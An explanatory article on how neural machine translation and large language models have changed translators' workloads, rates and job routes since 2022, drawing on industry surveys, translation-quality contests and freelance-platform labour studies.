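# Generative AI and the livelihoods of translators since 2022

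## How translation is bought and paid for, and what language models changed

Companies, courts, publishers, governments and private individuals buy translations, and most translators work freelance. Translators work with written text and interpreters with speech, but official statistics often count the two together. In late 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model, a general text system that can translate, revise and follow instructions about style. Since then, translators have had it both as a tool and as a competitor for work.

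Many translators report less work and lower pay. This is hard to attribute to language models, because software already translated a good deal of commercial text before ChatGPT, and buyers already asked for discounts because of it. So it helps to know how the trade worked in 2022.

### From client to freelancer

A pump manufacturer that needs a 10,000-word manual in German and has no translators on staff might send the file to a translation agency, also called a language service company. The agency quotes a price, and a project manager there offers the job to a freelancer at a lower rate, often with a short deadline. The freelancer translates the manual, a second linguist may check it, and the agency delivers it and bills the manufacturer. The manufacturer and the agency agree on the price of the job, but the agency usually proposes the freelancer's rate. A freelancer who finds the rate too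 low can negotiate or decline, in which case the agency offers the job to the next freelancer on its list.

The agency keeps the difference, its gross margin, and pays its own staff out of it. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2022* (2022), a yearly opinion survey, drew answers from 264 agencies and 745 freelancers. The agencies had 59% of their staff in production, which includes project managers, and the rest in administration, management, sales and marketing. Only about half of the agencies included project management when they calculated their margin, so margins are hard to compare between agencies. Agencies got roughly 22% of their business from other agencies, and in those cases each agency takes a margin before a freelancer gets an offer.

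Freelancers bear most of the loss in a slow month, because an agency that outsources pays them only for the work it sends, while its project managers still receive a salary. Not every agency relies heavily on outsourcing, though; 31% outsourced less than a quarter of their business, and 7% outsourced none. Freelancers told ELIS Research that unpredictable volumes and income were a source of stress, and 32% needed other work to supplement their income. Freelancers without a private pension usually gave unstable earnings as the reason.

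A freelancer can also work for a direct client, with no agency in between. The pump manufacturer then pays the whole price to the translator. The translator negotiates that price but also has to find the client, arrange any second reading and collect payment. Direct clients supplied about 45% of freelancers' business in 2022. More freelancers expected that share to rise (26%) than to fall (9%), and they saw bypassing agencies as one of their main opportunities.

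In-house translators work for a company or public body whose main business is something else, and their employer keeps paying them when there is little to translate. Public administrations that answered the survey mostly kept translation in-house, while private companies preferred to outsource it. Asked to score their salary and benefits out of ten, staff at international public agencies gave 8.8, language staff in private companies 5.9, and employees of translation agencies 5.1. Only 70 language departments and other buyers took part, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

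### Paying by the word

Translators usually charge by the word. A per-word rate is easy to quote and check, and it also makes discounting simple, since a buyer can argue for paying less for some words than for others.

The oldest argument for paying translators less than the full rate is based on translation memory, a database of earlier translations. The software searches the database for full or partial matches to sentences in a new file and offers the stored versions. To take an invented example, if 4,000 words of a 10,000-word manual match last year's edition, and the agency pays a quarter of the normal rate for those, the freelancer earns the equivalent of 7,000 words. The method is standard, and by 2022 it was hard to avoid. Only 12% of freelancers never used translation memory tools, down from 23% in 2017.

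Post-editing applies the same logic to text that nobody has translated before. Software produces a draft and a human corrects it, usually for less than the rate for translating from scratch. By 2017 the practice was established enough for the International Organization for Standardization to publish a standard for it. In 2022 most agencies paid a special per-word rate for post-editing, while others took a percentage off the normal rate. ELIS Research saw little prospect of hourly pay becoming the norm. In Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, Arle Lommel of the market research firm CSA put the 2023 price of such a service at about 60% of that of a conventional human translation, which is a rough guide to the size of the discount.

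A per-word rate for post-editing ignores the quality of the draft. It pays the same per word for a draft that needs a few commas as for one that can take longer to repair than to retranslate. Most respondents to the 2022 survey preferred a method that accounted for the quality of the raw output, but a flat rate is easier to administer.

### Neural machine translation and the market before ChatGPT

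Machine translation is any translation done by software. Neural machine translation, the kind in wide use from 2016, relies on systems built specifically for translation. They are trained on large collections of sentences paired with human translations, and their internal settings are adjusted until they can produce plausible translations of new sentences. Google Translate and DeepL are familiar examples. These systems typically translated one sentence at a time and returned one answer, and users had little ability to specify who would read the text or why.

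The output was fluent, and some researchers announced that machines had reached parity with human translators. Others traced those announcements to poor evaluation practices, as *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) recounts. *Bridging language barriers* (2023), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly rich countries, lists irony, metaphor, cultural references, and gender left unmarked in the source language as remaining problems. It adds that such a system cannot detect its own uncertainty and ask the client what was meant.

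Translators used machine translation less in their everyday work than discussion of it suggested. More than 70% of freelancers used it at least occasionally in 2022, but freelancers and agencies both estimated that it accounted for a little under a quarter of their work. People who taught translation guessed that the share was 55%.

Meanwhile, the number of advertised jobs stayed roughly constant as neural systems became a standard tool. For the OECD's *Not lost in translation*, Francesca Borgonovi and two colleagues mapped online vacancies for translators and interpreters from 2015 to 2019 in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. According to Marques (2023), *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, a summary from the company that supplied the data, vacancies in Britain dropped markedly between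 2016 and 2017 and then levelled off. Over the whole period, they rose in France, Germany and Italy but not in Sweden.

The average advertisement in the English-speaking countries listed 8 skills in 2015 and 12 in 2019. By 2019, more than 4.5% listed editing or post-editing. The share that listed general skills such as teamwork and communication rose from 47% to around 70%.

This is decent evidence that neural machine translation did not wipe out salaried posts before 2020, but much weaker evidence about the profession as a whole. An agency can halve the work it sends to freelancers without advertising fewer jobs, and pay can fall while the number of advertisements holds steady, a concern the OECD analysts themselves raised. National totals can also hide local losses. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) found that translator employment declined in the parts of the United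 States where people took up Google Translate most.

The newsletter Understanding AI compared US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2010 and 2021. The number of translators and interpreters had risen 19%, to 69,400, but their median income had fallen 8% after inflation, from $60,357 to $55,483 in 2023 dollars. Mark Hemming, a British translator, told the newsletter that rates had barely moved in 10 or 12 years.

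Price pressure was already a common complaint in the 2022 survey, where 77% of freelancers and 74% of agencies named it as a challenge. Of the freelancers, 68% earned enough from freelancing alone, including 66% of the women and 73% of the men. National associations counted 81% of the freelancers as members, with 83% of the women and 71% of the men belonging, which implies that about five women responded for every man. Because the associations helped run the survey, it mostly reached people established in the profession. Beginners and people who had left may have been having a harder time.

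The mood in early 2022 was fairly good, despite the complaints. Work had recovered from the pandemic, and both agencies and freelancers expected to raise their prices that year. ELIS Research thought the year might be a turning point after years of stagnation and erosion. Comparisons that start in 2022 therefore measure from a rebound, which can make the later decline look steeper than it would from, say, 2019.

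### What language models added

A large language model learns by predicting what comes next in general text in many languages, most of it without a matching translation. Further training teaches it to carry out written requests, including requests to translate. Language models and dedicated machine translation systems are closely related. Google first used the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017. By 2026, developers of machine translation had moved almost entirely to language models, according to *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a translation model built at the AI company Cohere.

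Older systems considered only a small part of a text at a time. A language model can process a whole document, so it may translate a term the same way on page nine as on page one. Long documents are still hard to translate well. When the Cohere team submitted a text of about 9,900 words in a single request, DeepL's newest service scored highest on an automatic measure, with 56.5 out of 100. Cohere's own model scored 48.9 and Google Translate 21.3.

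Instructions make a larger practical difference. An agency's client often has a glossary, a list of approved terms for its products, and used to rely on a human translator to follow it. In Cohere's test, the model used the prescribed term about 90% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepL and 38% for Google Translate. The test somewhat favoured language models because it supplied the glossary in a written request, the form of input they are built for. After human evaluators found that early versions handled formality and idioms badly, the team trained the model on examples labelled formal or informal in eight languages and on hundreds of thousands of translated idiomatic sentences.

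Language models can also revise translations, a step for which agencies pay a second linguist. Cohere's model can draft a translation, mark the errors in it, and rewrite the marked passages. This raised the team's main automatic score modestly, from 83.6 to 84.4. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version from the University of Amsterdam. A model writes a series of drafts, each refining the ones before, and language models then compare the drafts in pairs and select one by vote.

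Anyone with a phone already had free translation in 2022. Chatbots also let clients say what the text was for, ask for a friendlier version, or skip the original and write directly in the foreign language. Some of those clients had never used an agency, so agencies did not lose work from them, but others had. One reader who commented on the Understanding AI article in 2023 expected demand to fall considerably, above all for work into and out of English, because non-native speakers would write their own foreign-language texts or correct the machine's output themselves.

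The official description of the job has also changed. *Competence Framework 2026* (Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues, 2026) sets out what graduates of the European Union's network of translation degrees should be able to do, and gives language models and neural machine translation as the reason for the new edition. Besides translating, graduates should be able to post-edit automatic output and judge its quality, compile glossaries, build workflows around the software and advise clients on language.

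### How well current systems translate

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds the main public contest for translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 round, in which professional annotators marked errors in the output of competing systems and in human translations of the same texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, reached the top group in 14 of 15 language pairs, while the human translations did so in 6.

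A translator could fairly object to the choice of texts behind this result. The organisers picked material such as news, social media posts, speech transcripts and fiction partly because annotators without specialist knowledge could judge it. The test did not include contracts or patient leaflets, which account for a good part of the money in translation. The English "literary" text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. In separate tests, the leading systems still struggled with specialist terminology, non-standard writing and grammatical gender.

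A system that beats the average human reference can still make many mistakes. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere had people check one strong system, slightly weaker than Cohere's own, on the 2026 contest texts in nine widely used languages. The checkers found at least one major error in 24% of segments, each about a paragraph long. The figure was 37% for German and under 12% for Italian. Such errors hardly matter to a shopper reading product reviews, but the pump manufacturer has to find them before its customers do, so someone has to read every paragraph.

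There is some evidence that people editing a machine draft produce better translations than either machines alone or people translating from scratch. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used a language model to mark errors in the 2026 entries. Post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every system, while human translations from scratch ranked mid-table at 13.3, behind GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the researchers had no human ratings to check these results against, and they warn that an automatic judge may give higher scores to wording that stays close to the source and penalise the freer choices of people translating from scratch.

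The quality of machine translation still varies by language, though less than it did. In 2023 the OECD analysts expected the gap between widely and rarely written languages to grow, because neural systems needed large amounts of translated text, which the smaller languages lack. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) tested current systems on both kinds of language. Each cell in the table gives the scores of two automatic judges, out of 100.

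| System | English and widely used languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and minority languages of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 92 / 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 / 93 | 95 / 91 | 91 / 70 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89 / 88 | 79 / 78 | 56 / 51 |

The two leading language models lose few or no points between the first column and the second. Microsoft's dedicated service loses about ten, and far more on the last group, which includes Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian in its traditional script. In that last column, however, the two judges' scores for the same language-model translations differ by about twenty points, so at least one judge is unreliable there. The Cohere team had the same problem when a round of training guided by an automatic judge made its model worse in a few lower-resource languages, which the team blamed on the judge.

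Human checks are scarcer there. One is *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), for Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with little written material. Healthcare professionals rated human and machine versions of 100 medical texts. Both versions scored high, but the human one was significantly better on both medical accuracy and fluency.

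## Which texts still go to a human translator

Clients consider more than quality when deciding whether to hire a translator. The pump manufacturer from the earlier example may need to translate supplier emails, a web shop, a safety manual and occasionally documents for a lawsuit. A clumsy sentence in the web shop does the company little harm, but a wrong one in the manual could injure someone. It therefore makes sense for the company to handle these texts differently, in some cases without a translator.

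### Five routes from source to translation

At the cheap end of the market, the client hires nobody. An employee pastes a Polish supplier's email into a chatbot to translate it, and because there is no invoice, the job doesn't appear in industry statistics. Translation also comes bundled with software that businesses already use. Nimdzi (2026), a market research firm that ranks the largest language companies, names Uber, Shopify and Canva among the companies from outside the industry that now offer it, and thinks this part of the market is growing mostly unseen.

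It is hard to say how much of this text would otherwise have gone to a translator, but half of the language companies in Nimdzi's survey expected lower revenue in 2026 from clients who were taking up AI. Among translation departments inside companies and public bodies, almost half of those that answered ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) feared that AI might weaken their position. One likely reason is that colleagues can now translate for themselves.

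A client can also pay an agency for machine output that no person edits. A chatbot can translate for free, but the agency also deals with the file formats, loads the client's glossary and sends back twenty language versions on time. Among the AI services that companies in Nimdzi's survey offered, AI-generated translation (70%) was almost as common as editing AI-generated text (72%). These are percentages of companies, so a firm that sold one unedited job counts as much as a firm that earns most of its income from such jobs.

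A more selective method is to use software to choose what a person reads. A program scores each translation by comparing it with the original sentence. The agency delivers translations that score above a set threshold and sends the rest to a translator. Suppose the web shop has 1,000 product descriptions and 240 of the translations contain a major error, the rate Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere found in one strong system's output. If the program flags four in five of the bad translations, along with 108 good ones, the translator receives 300 descriptions. The other 700 go online unread, and 48 of them, about one in fifteen, contain a major error. A shop selling pumps might accept that error rate, but a hospital publishing drug doses could not. The translator gets only 30% of the text, and it is the more difficult part.

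This kind of sorting seems to have been uncommon in Europe until recently. In 2025, only 16% of agencies surveyed by ELIS Research said they used quality evaluation tools, down from 28% a year earlier, partly because the companies that answered were smaller on average. By 2026, Nimdzi regarded automatic scoring as nothing new in agencies' job management software.

Other agencies order post-editing of every sentence, and some clients still pay for a translation from scratch. Even then, the translator may start from a machine draft. In the 2025 survey, 69% of freelancers used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58% the year before. Freelancers used machine translation in 54% of their projects overall. Clients, mostly agencies, had already machine-translated the text in 24% of projects before sending it, so in about 30% the translator had chosen to start from a draft.

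### What decides the route

The choice depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do. A presentation at the European Commission's *Language Technology Landscape Conference 2024* (2024) said that buyers used unedited machine output only for low-risk, fast-moving text. But according to Nimdzi, buyers in 2025 sometimes used raw AI output for content they had earlier classed as unsuitable for machine translation, and some returned to language companies after embarrassing failures. Nimdzi doesn't report how many left or how many returned, and it may overstate the returns because much of its information comes from companies that sell human review.

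Nimdzi expects clients to keep paying human translators for texts that affect brand recognition or customer loyalty. A flat advertising slogan is not dangerous, but the public sees it, whereas an internal memo with equally flat prose still serves its purpose.

Translators of less common languages used to be fairly well protected from machine translation. A company that trusted a machine with Spanish would still hire a person for Khmer. The leading language models now lose few points in tests on many smaller languages, as the previous section described, and suppliers have extended their coverage. DeepL's newest system handles more than 100 languages. But the client usually can't read the result. Its staff may well spot a bad German sentence but would have no chance with a bad Khmer one, so the case for hiring someone to check the translation is strongest in languages where such people are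 hardest to find.

Human translators were once the obvious choice for confidential text, such as a merger plan, because pasting it into a free online service is risky. In *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”*, 余 and 李 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that some Chinese buyers worry about the security of AI translation, and that nearly half of the companies there respond by having people handle sensitive material and by using encryption. But a human translator is no longer the only safe choice. Google and Cohere have released translation models small enough to run on a company's own machines, so a law firm can translate a contract without sending it to an outside service or a human translator.

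European rules on medical devices and corporate reporting require companies to issue documents in several languages, and Nimdzi expects these rules to sustain demand for specialised translation. Their effect is indirect, because a company that must supply a German leaflet does not have to hire a translator to produce it. The rules mostly make errors expensive, and a company that may have to answer for a text in court wants a person to have checked it.

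Nimdzi goes further and describes healthcare, life sciences, defence, finance and law as shielded from full automation because they still require expert human oversight. Freelancers' answers to ELIS Research give some reason to doubt how much this protects translators' work. Government and healthcare had become their leading sectors, but business from legal and financial clients was among the worst-performing in 2024. Contracts may still require human oversight but employ fewer people, for example if one lawyer-linguist reviews what three translators used to write.

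### How much text goes each way

China has the most complete breakdown, in the *2026 China Translation Industry Development Report*, which the Translators Association of China released at its annual conference in Wuhan in April 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Translate and transform*, lists the report among the results of the association's work with provincial partners. The figures here come from two press accounts of the report. 余 and 李 put unedited machine translation and post-editing together at more than 66% of projects delivered in 2025. According to 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, told a book fair there in June that nearly 30% of tasks were done by technology alone and about 40% by post-editing. The two accounts are consistent and, at least officially, leave roughly a third of the work to people translating without a machine draft. Peng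 also said that 99.1% of professional translators work with machines in some way.

These are shares of projects or tasks, so a product label counts the same as a 300-page tender. The machine's share of the words is higher than 30% if companies send it their longest, most repetitive jobs, and lower if they send it mostly labels. Neither account describes how the association collected its data. The percentages also cover only what translation companies deliver, so they leave out employees who translate text themselves with a chatbot.

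The European figures cover more years than the Chinese ones, but what they measure is vaguer. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* compares the later ELIS surveys, which put machine translation's share of the work above 30% in 2023, at 40% in 2024 and above 50% in 2025, up from a little under a quarter in 2022. Agencies also reported using AI in 34% of projects. Different people answer each year, and ELIS Research warns that the answers are opinions, not measurements, but a doubling in three years is too large to be explained by a changing sample. The European question covers any use of machine translation in a project, whether the output went out unread or a translator rewrote it line by line, so the 50% is not comparable with China's 66%.

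Buyers in the same survey report a more traditional mix of work. Post-editing made up on average 16% of the work that language departments outsourced, and only 2% for national public agencies. Only 71 departments took part, many of them public, so the sample may lean towards cautious clients. Agencies and freelancers may also use machine translation on many jobs that clients ordered as human translation.

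There is less evidence for Britain. The trade body ATC (2026) interviewed companies with a dozen to several hundred employees and found that almost all of them use AI, though how much they use it varies widely.

### Would cheaper translation create more work?

Many in the industry argue that cheaper translation will create more work for people. Clients who once translated only their manual will also translate the training videos, the support pages and ten years of blog posts, and some of that extra text will need people. Nimdzi describes a hopeful version in which clients keep their budgets steady and translate ten times as much.

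*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, explains that a technology which lowers prices can raise employment if customers respond by buying much more. History gives this argument some support, since the profession in the United States grew during the 2010s while free machine translation was spreading.

If machines take over part of the translation market, customers must buy more translation overall for people to keep the same amount of work. The total must grow by a factor of one divided by the human share, which rises steeply as that share shrinks. For example, if people translate all 100 million words in a market each year and machines take over 60%, people are left with 40 million. For people to translate 100 million words again with a 40% share, the market would have to grow to 250 million words, or 2.5 times its old size.

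| Share of words that machines take | Growth in total volume needed | Years at 10% growth a year | Years at 20% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 5 times | 16.9 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 10 times | 24.2 | 12.6 |

So a tenfold increase would more than make up for a machine share of 60%. But this calculation optimistically assumes that new text will be divided between people and machines in the same way as the old. Clients left most of the untranslated text of 2022 that way because they didn't think it was worth a translator's fee. If people get only 10% of the new words, the market above would have to grow by 600 million words, to seven times its old size, to replace the 60 million they lost.

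Word counts also overstate human work when some of the words are post-edited. Suppose that 30% of words go out as unedited machine translation, 40% are post-edited and 30% are translated from scratch by people, which is close to the Chinese shares, and that correcting a word takes half as long as translating one. Human working time is then half what it would be if people translated every word from scratch, and volume has to double to make up the difference.

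The steady budget is also a problem. If a client spent €100,000 a year on human translation and now spends the same amount on ten times as many words, it cannot be paying translators more in total, and it is paying them less if any of the money goes to software. Translators' combined income cannot rise unless clients spend more, however much they translate.

Changes in volume so far partly support both sides. There is certainly more text to translate. Nimdzi describes an explosion in the volume of content and says large companies can now afford to translate much that they previously didn't, though it does not measure how much of it they do translate. In China, platforms that publish web novels abroad use AI to translate tens of millions of characters a day, according to an official whom Zhang quotes. At 4,000 characters per translator per day, even ten million would require 2,500 people.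 Most of those chapters would probably have stayed in Chinese without AI, so translators neither lost that work nor gained much from it.

By contrast, Nimdzi reports that order volumes at language companies fell further in 2025 than in 2024. Demand fell overall in Europe and North America, which together account for about 77% of client spending, and rose in Asia and the southern hemisphere. Some companies could process enormous volumes but had no clients with that much to translate. A pump manufacturer, for example, has no use for translations into languages its customers don't read, however little they cost.

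Demand for post-editing, which was supposed to replace translation from scratch, may also be past its peak. Post-editing had the largest rise in demand of any service Nimdzi tracks in 2024, but demand for it fell in 2025. The evidence is mixed, since about four in ten companies still said that generative AI had brought them more post-editing. Still, a fall so soon after a boom fits a market in which clients who have stopped paying for translation later stop paying for correction too.

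Sceptics can also point to forecasts. *Love's labour's found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026), a study of freelance translators in Britain, cites 2024 research by CSA that found the market for human translation shrinking and predicted a further decline. Nimdzi's main forecast is that the whole industry, including interpreting and data work, will grow by about 1% a year until 2030. In its optimistic forecast, spending is a third higher by then. The number of words translated could grow faster than spending because prices are falling, but neither forecast suggests the start of a boom in paid human work.

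Nimdzi attributes weak orders partly to tariffs, wars and cuts in public spending, which would have hurt translation even without AI. Some of the missing business may also have moved to companies that are not counted as part of the industry. The value of China's translation output fell in 2025, but Peng argued that this was no cause for gloom, because the official figure leaves out translation sold by technology firms. That is a fair point about the industry, but it is less reassuring for translators, because technology firms that sell automatic translation need far fewer of them per million words.

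People and machines together probably translate more text than they did in 2022, but the part done by people has probably shrunk, at least in Europe and North America. The optimists could still be right over a longer period, but only if the volume of translated text grows by several hundred per cent and clients want people to translate a good part of the new text.

### What exposure rankings measure

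In 2025 Microsoft researchers ranked occupations by how well AI's capabilities matched their work, and interpreters and translators came first. Such rankings measure what researchers call "exposure" or something similar, which is much narrower than a forecast of which jobs will disappear, though newspapers tend to present them as forecasts.

Most exposure rankings break an occupation into tasks. Experts or language models judge whether AI could do each task or speed it up, and their answers add up to a score for the occupation. Microsoft's team instead looked at what people asked the company's chatbot to do and matched those requests to the activities that make up each occupation. Translators were almost certain to score high, because translating text is the core of their job and one of the most common things people ask a chatbot to do. But the evidence of exposure includes requests from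 people who would never have hired a translator, such as tourists who want a menu translated.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed many of these measures and found that they assess whether automating a task is technically feasible. They leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether anyone does it, and how soon. That covers most of what decides the route of a text: who is liable for a mistake, whether the client can judge the result, whether the document may leave the building. The scores also tend to be higher for better-paid occupations, and the review concludes that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. A translator who finishes twice as many pages with a machine draft is exposed, and so is one whose client has stopped calling.

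The ranking gives interpreters and translators a single combined score, but their markets have since diverged. Nimdzi describes interpreting as the strongest sector in the language industry in 2025, still growing and with healthy margins. Orders for written translation fell that same year.

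## Demand and earnings on online freelance platforms

Falling orders and high exposure scores are consistent with language models replacing translators' work, but tariffs and budget cuts could also have reduced orders. To separate these causes, researchers need records of individual jobs and a comparison group of workers whom language models have mostly not affected. Online freelance platforms come closest to providing both.

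On platforms such as Upwork, clients post jobs, such as translating a product page into Portuguese, and freelancers send in proposals. The platform records when a freelancer takes the job, what the client pays and how the client rates the result. Contracts are short and have no notice period, so a client who switches to a chatbot can stop hiring the same day. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that turnover is high and regulation light, so demand and earnings react quickly.

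ChatGPT's sudden release on 30 November 2022 also makes its effect easier to separate from gradual changes, such as the spread of translation memory, which would not produce a break at that date. Effects are harder to isolate in studies of local labour markets, such as Llanos-Paredes and Frey's comparison of 695 American areas, because the technology spread over years.

### How difference-in-differences works

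Suppose a group of translators accepts 100 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 80 afterwards. The drop of 20 could have several causes, including a weak economy. So a researcher also follows freelancers whom ChatGPT hardly affects, such as people who draw building plans, and finds that they went from 100 jobs to 95. The researcher treats that drop of 5 as the effect of conditions across the whole platform, and attributes the translators' remaining drop of 15 to ChatGPT. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one before-and-after difference from another.

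The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT, which nobody can check directly. If the people drawing plans lost their 5 jobs to a building slump that didn't affect translators, the true effect was 20 and the estimate of 15 is too low. If a building boom had instead raised their jobs to 110, the estimate would be 30, which is too high. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but that doesn't rule out a slump that starts later.

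### Translators and construction designers

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compared the work histories of 7,181 freelancers in translation and localisation with those of 6,293 in construction design, on a platform with users in more than 180 countries. They excluded anyone who had not accepted a job before November 2022, then compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. They left out November and December 2022 because of the holidays and because some people might have reacted early.

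At the start, translators took more jobs at lower prices than designers did, so the researchers matched translators with designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs. This left 2,276 workers across both groups, about a fifth of the active ones. The matched translators charged roughly a fifth more per job than translators on the platform generally, so the results describe better-paid translators.

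After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs relative to the designers, and their earnings from translation fell 29.7%. The earnings figure comes from a coefficient of −0.353 on a logarithmic scale (e^−0.353 = 0.703). The decline in accepted jobs grew from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% in September, perhaps because clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. Translators in the United States fared no differently from those elsewhere.

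Web developers, by contrast, accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more, based on the same kind of matched comparison with designers. Qiao and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that ChatGPT at the time could complete most of a typical translation job but only parts of a website, so clients still needed the developer, who could now work faster.

### Why 9% fewer jobs can mean 30% less work

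Jobs fell by 9% and earnings by 30%, a gap that is probably an arithmetic effect of how little work most people on the platform have, rather than a collapse in the price of each job. Translators averaged 0.43 translation jobs a month and earned about 112 a month from them, presumably in US dollars. In roughly four months out of five, a translator had no translation jobs.

Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every number before taking logarithms. Qiao and colleagues kept months without jobs in their data, so they must have done something similar. If they added one, the 9% is a fall in "jobs plus one". For a translator with the average 0.43 jobs, 9% of 1.43 is 0.13 jobs, or 30% of their work. The two headline figures are then consistent without assuming that prices fell.

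The estimated 29.7% fall in earnings has a related problem, because its size depends on the unit in which earnings are entered. The underlying coefficient of −0.353 is about what would result if, in any given month, six in every hundred translators went from one average-priced job to none. The same loss would come out as 47% with earnings in cents instead of dollars, and as 2% with earnings in thousands of dollars. The 29.7% figure is therefore not precise, but it may still be close to the truth. If only about 20 to 25 in every hundred translators have a job in a given month, losing six of those jobs is a drop of between a quarter and a third.

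The same arithmetic makes it risky to compare experienced and less experienced translators. Translators with an above-average record of past jobs lost about 14% on the plus-one scale, and the less experienced lost about 4%. Qiao and colleagues suggest that experience may have stopped being an advantage, or that experienced translators anticipated trouble and began to leave. But if a translator with four jobs a month loses a quarter of them, the scale shows a drop from 5 to 4, or 20%. If a translator with one job every ten months also loses a quarter, it shows a drop from 1.1 to 1.075, or about 2%. Experienced translators could therefore have lost the same share of their work as everyone else and still appear to have lost far more.

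### How much depends on the designers

Qiao and colleagues' estimate of translators' lost earnings fell from 29.7% to about 24% when they allowed each market its own time trend. It fell to about 15% when they replaced one-to-one matching with a weighted mix of designers that tracked the translators' earlier record. All three versions show a clear loss, but its estimated size varies considerably with the method.

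The use of construction designers as the comparison group is a bigger concern. The researchers repeated the exercise for eleven more markets with the same comparison group, and ten of the thirteen markets appeared to gain from ChatGPT. Photographers' earnings rose by 177% on this measure, but a text chatbot is unlikely to have nearly tripled their incomes within ten months. A slump in construction design during 2023 would have a similar effect on the figures, because earnings in the other markets are measured relative to the designers' earnings.

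If there was such a slump among designers, translators lost more than the study reports. Subtracting the photographers' coefficient from the translators' gives a loss of about 75%, but the two samples were not designed for that comparison, so the figure is unreliable. The ranking of the markets is more reliable than the percentages because a slump among designers would shift every market in the same direction. Of the thirteen markets, translation had the largest loss of jobs, and professional and business writing had the largest loss of earnings. Language tutoring and interpretation, which the platform groups together, was the only other market to lose jobs.

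Six months is also a short history. Before ChatGPT, the translators' relative earnings already varied considerably from month to month, with coefficients between −0.16 and +0.25. These are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the monthly losses after ChatGPT, between −0.17 and −0.37, are not far larger. The number of jobs is better evidence because it was much steadier before.

The study follows people who were on the platform before ChatGPT, and some of the jobs they lost may have gone to newcomers. Complete market records would show whether this happened, but the researchers couldn't collect them for translation because the number of translators exceeded the platform's search limits. They did get complete records for business writing, where the number of jobs that clients filled fell by about 24%. The number of translation jobs filled probably fell too.

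### The inflection point

To explain how one chatbot could hurt translators and help web developers, Qiao and colleagues built a model in which AI affects both a freelancer's costs and the number of clients. Let *a* be the share of the tasks in a job that AI can complete, from 0 to 1. A job that used to cost a freelancer *c* in time and effort now costs (1 − *a*)*c*. But as AI improves, some clients stop hiring, so the market potential *S*(*a*) shrinks. There are *n* freelancers who each choose how many jobs to take, and the price falls by *b* for every job that any of them adds. Under standard assumptions about competition, each freelancer ends up with

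*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / [*b*(*n* + 1)]

jobs. A small improvement in AI raises this number if the saving in cost is larger than the loss of market potential, and lowers it otherwise. The researchers assume that clients leave faster and faster as AI gets better. The loss then overtakes the saving at exactly one value of *a*, which they call the inflection point. Up to that point freelancers gain jobs and profit from better AI, and beyond it every improvement costs them both.

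As an example with invented numbers, let *c* be 40 and *S*(*a*) be 100 − 60*a*². The numerator is 60 when AI can do none of the tasks, peaks at about 67 when it can do a third of them, returns to 60 at two thirds, and falls to 40 when it can do them all. At the halfway point the numerator is still above 60, so a freelancer could reasonably think that AI was good for business.

The single turning point follows from the model's assumption about how clients leave, which could easily be wrong for translation. Clients who never cared much about quality may leave early, while hospitals and law firms keep using human translators however good the software gets. Market potential would then fall steeply at first and level off later, and the remaining translators could start to benefit from cheaper production. The model also keeps the number of freelancers fixed, so it leaves out the extra work that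 some would get when others quit.

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on the release of the more powerful GPT-4 in March 2023. Under their model, a market can gain from the first ChatGPT and then lose from GPT-4, but not the reverse. No market went from losing to gaining, but this is limited support because only three markets had lost from the first release. For translators, GPT-4 brought a further loss of about 2.5% on the plus-one scale, barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers acknowledge that their model cannot predict where an occupation's inflection point lies.

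### Google's neural system and ChatGPT compared

Translators on freelance platforms may have passed such a point well before ChatGPT. In *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied two waves of the technology on one large platform, using transactions from 2016 and 2017, when Google introduced neural machine translation, and from 2022 and 2023.

Google switched its languages to the neural system in stages, so researchers could compare language pairs that already had it with pairs that did not yet have it. This is a better comparison than translators against construction designers, because both groups are translators and a construction slump would not affect one more than the other. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who reviewed a 2023 version of the study, the new system cut the number of regular translation jobs by 13–20%. Translators' earnings also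 fell, but prices did not change significantly, so clients apparently bought less translation at about the same price.

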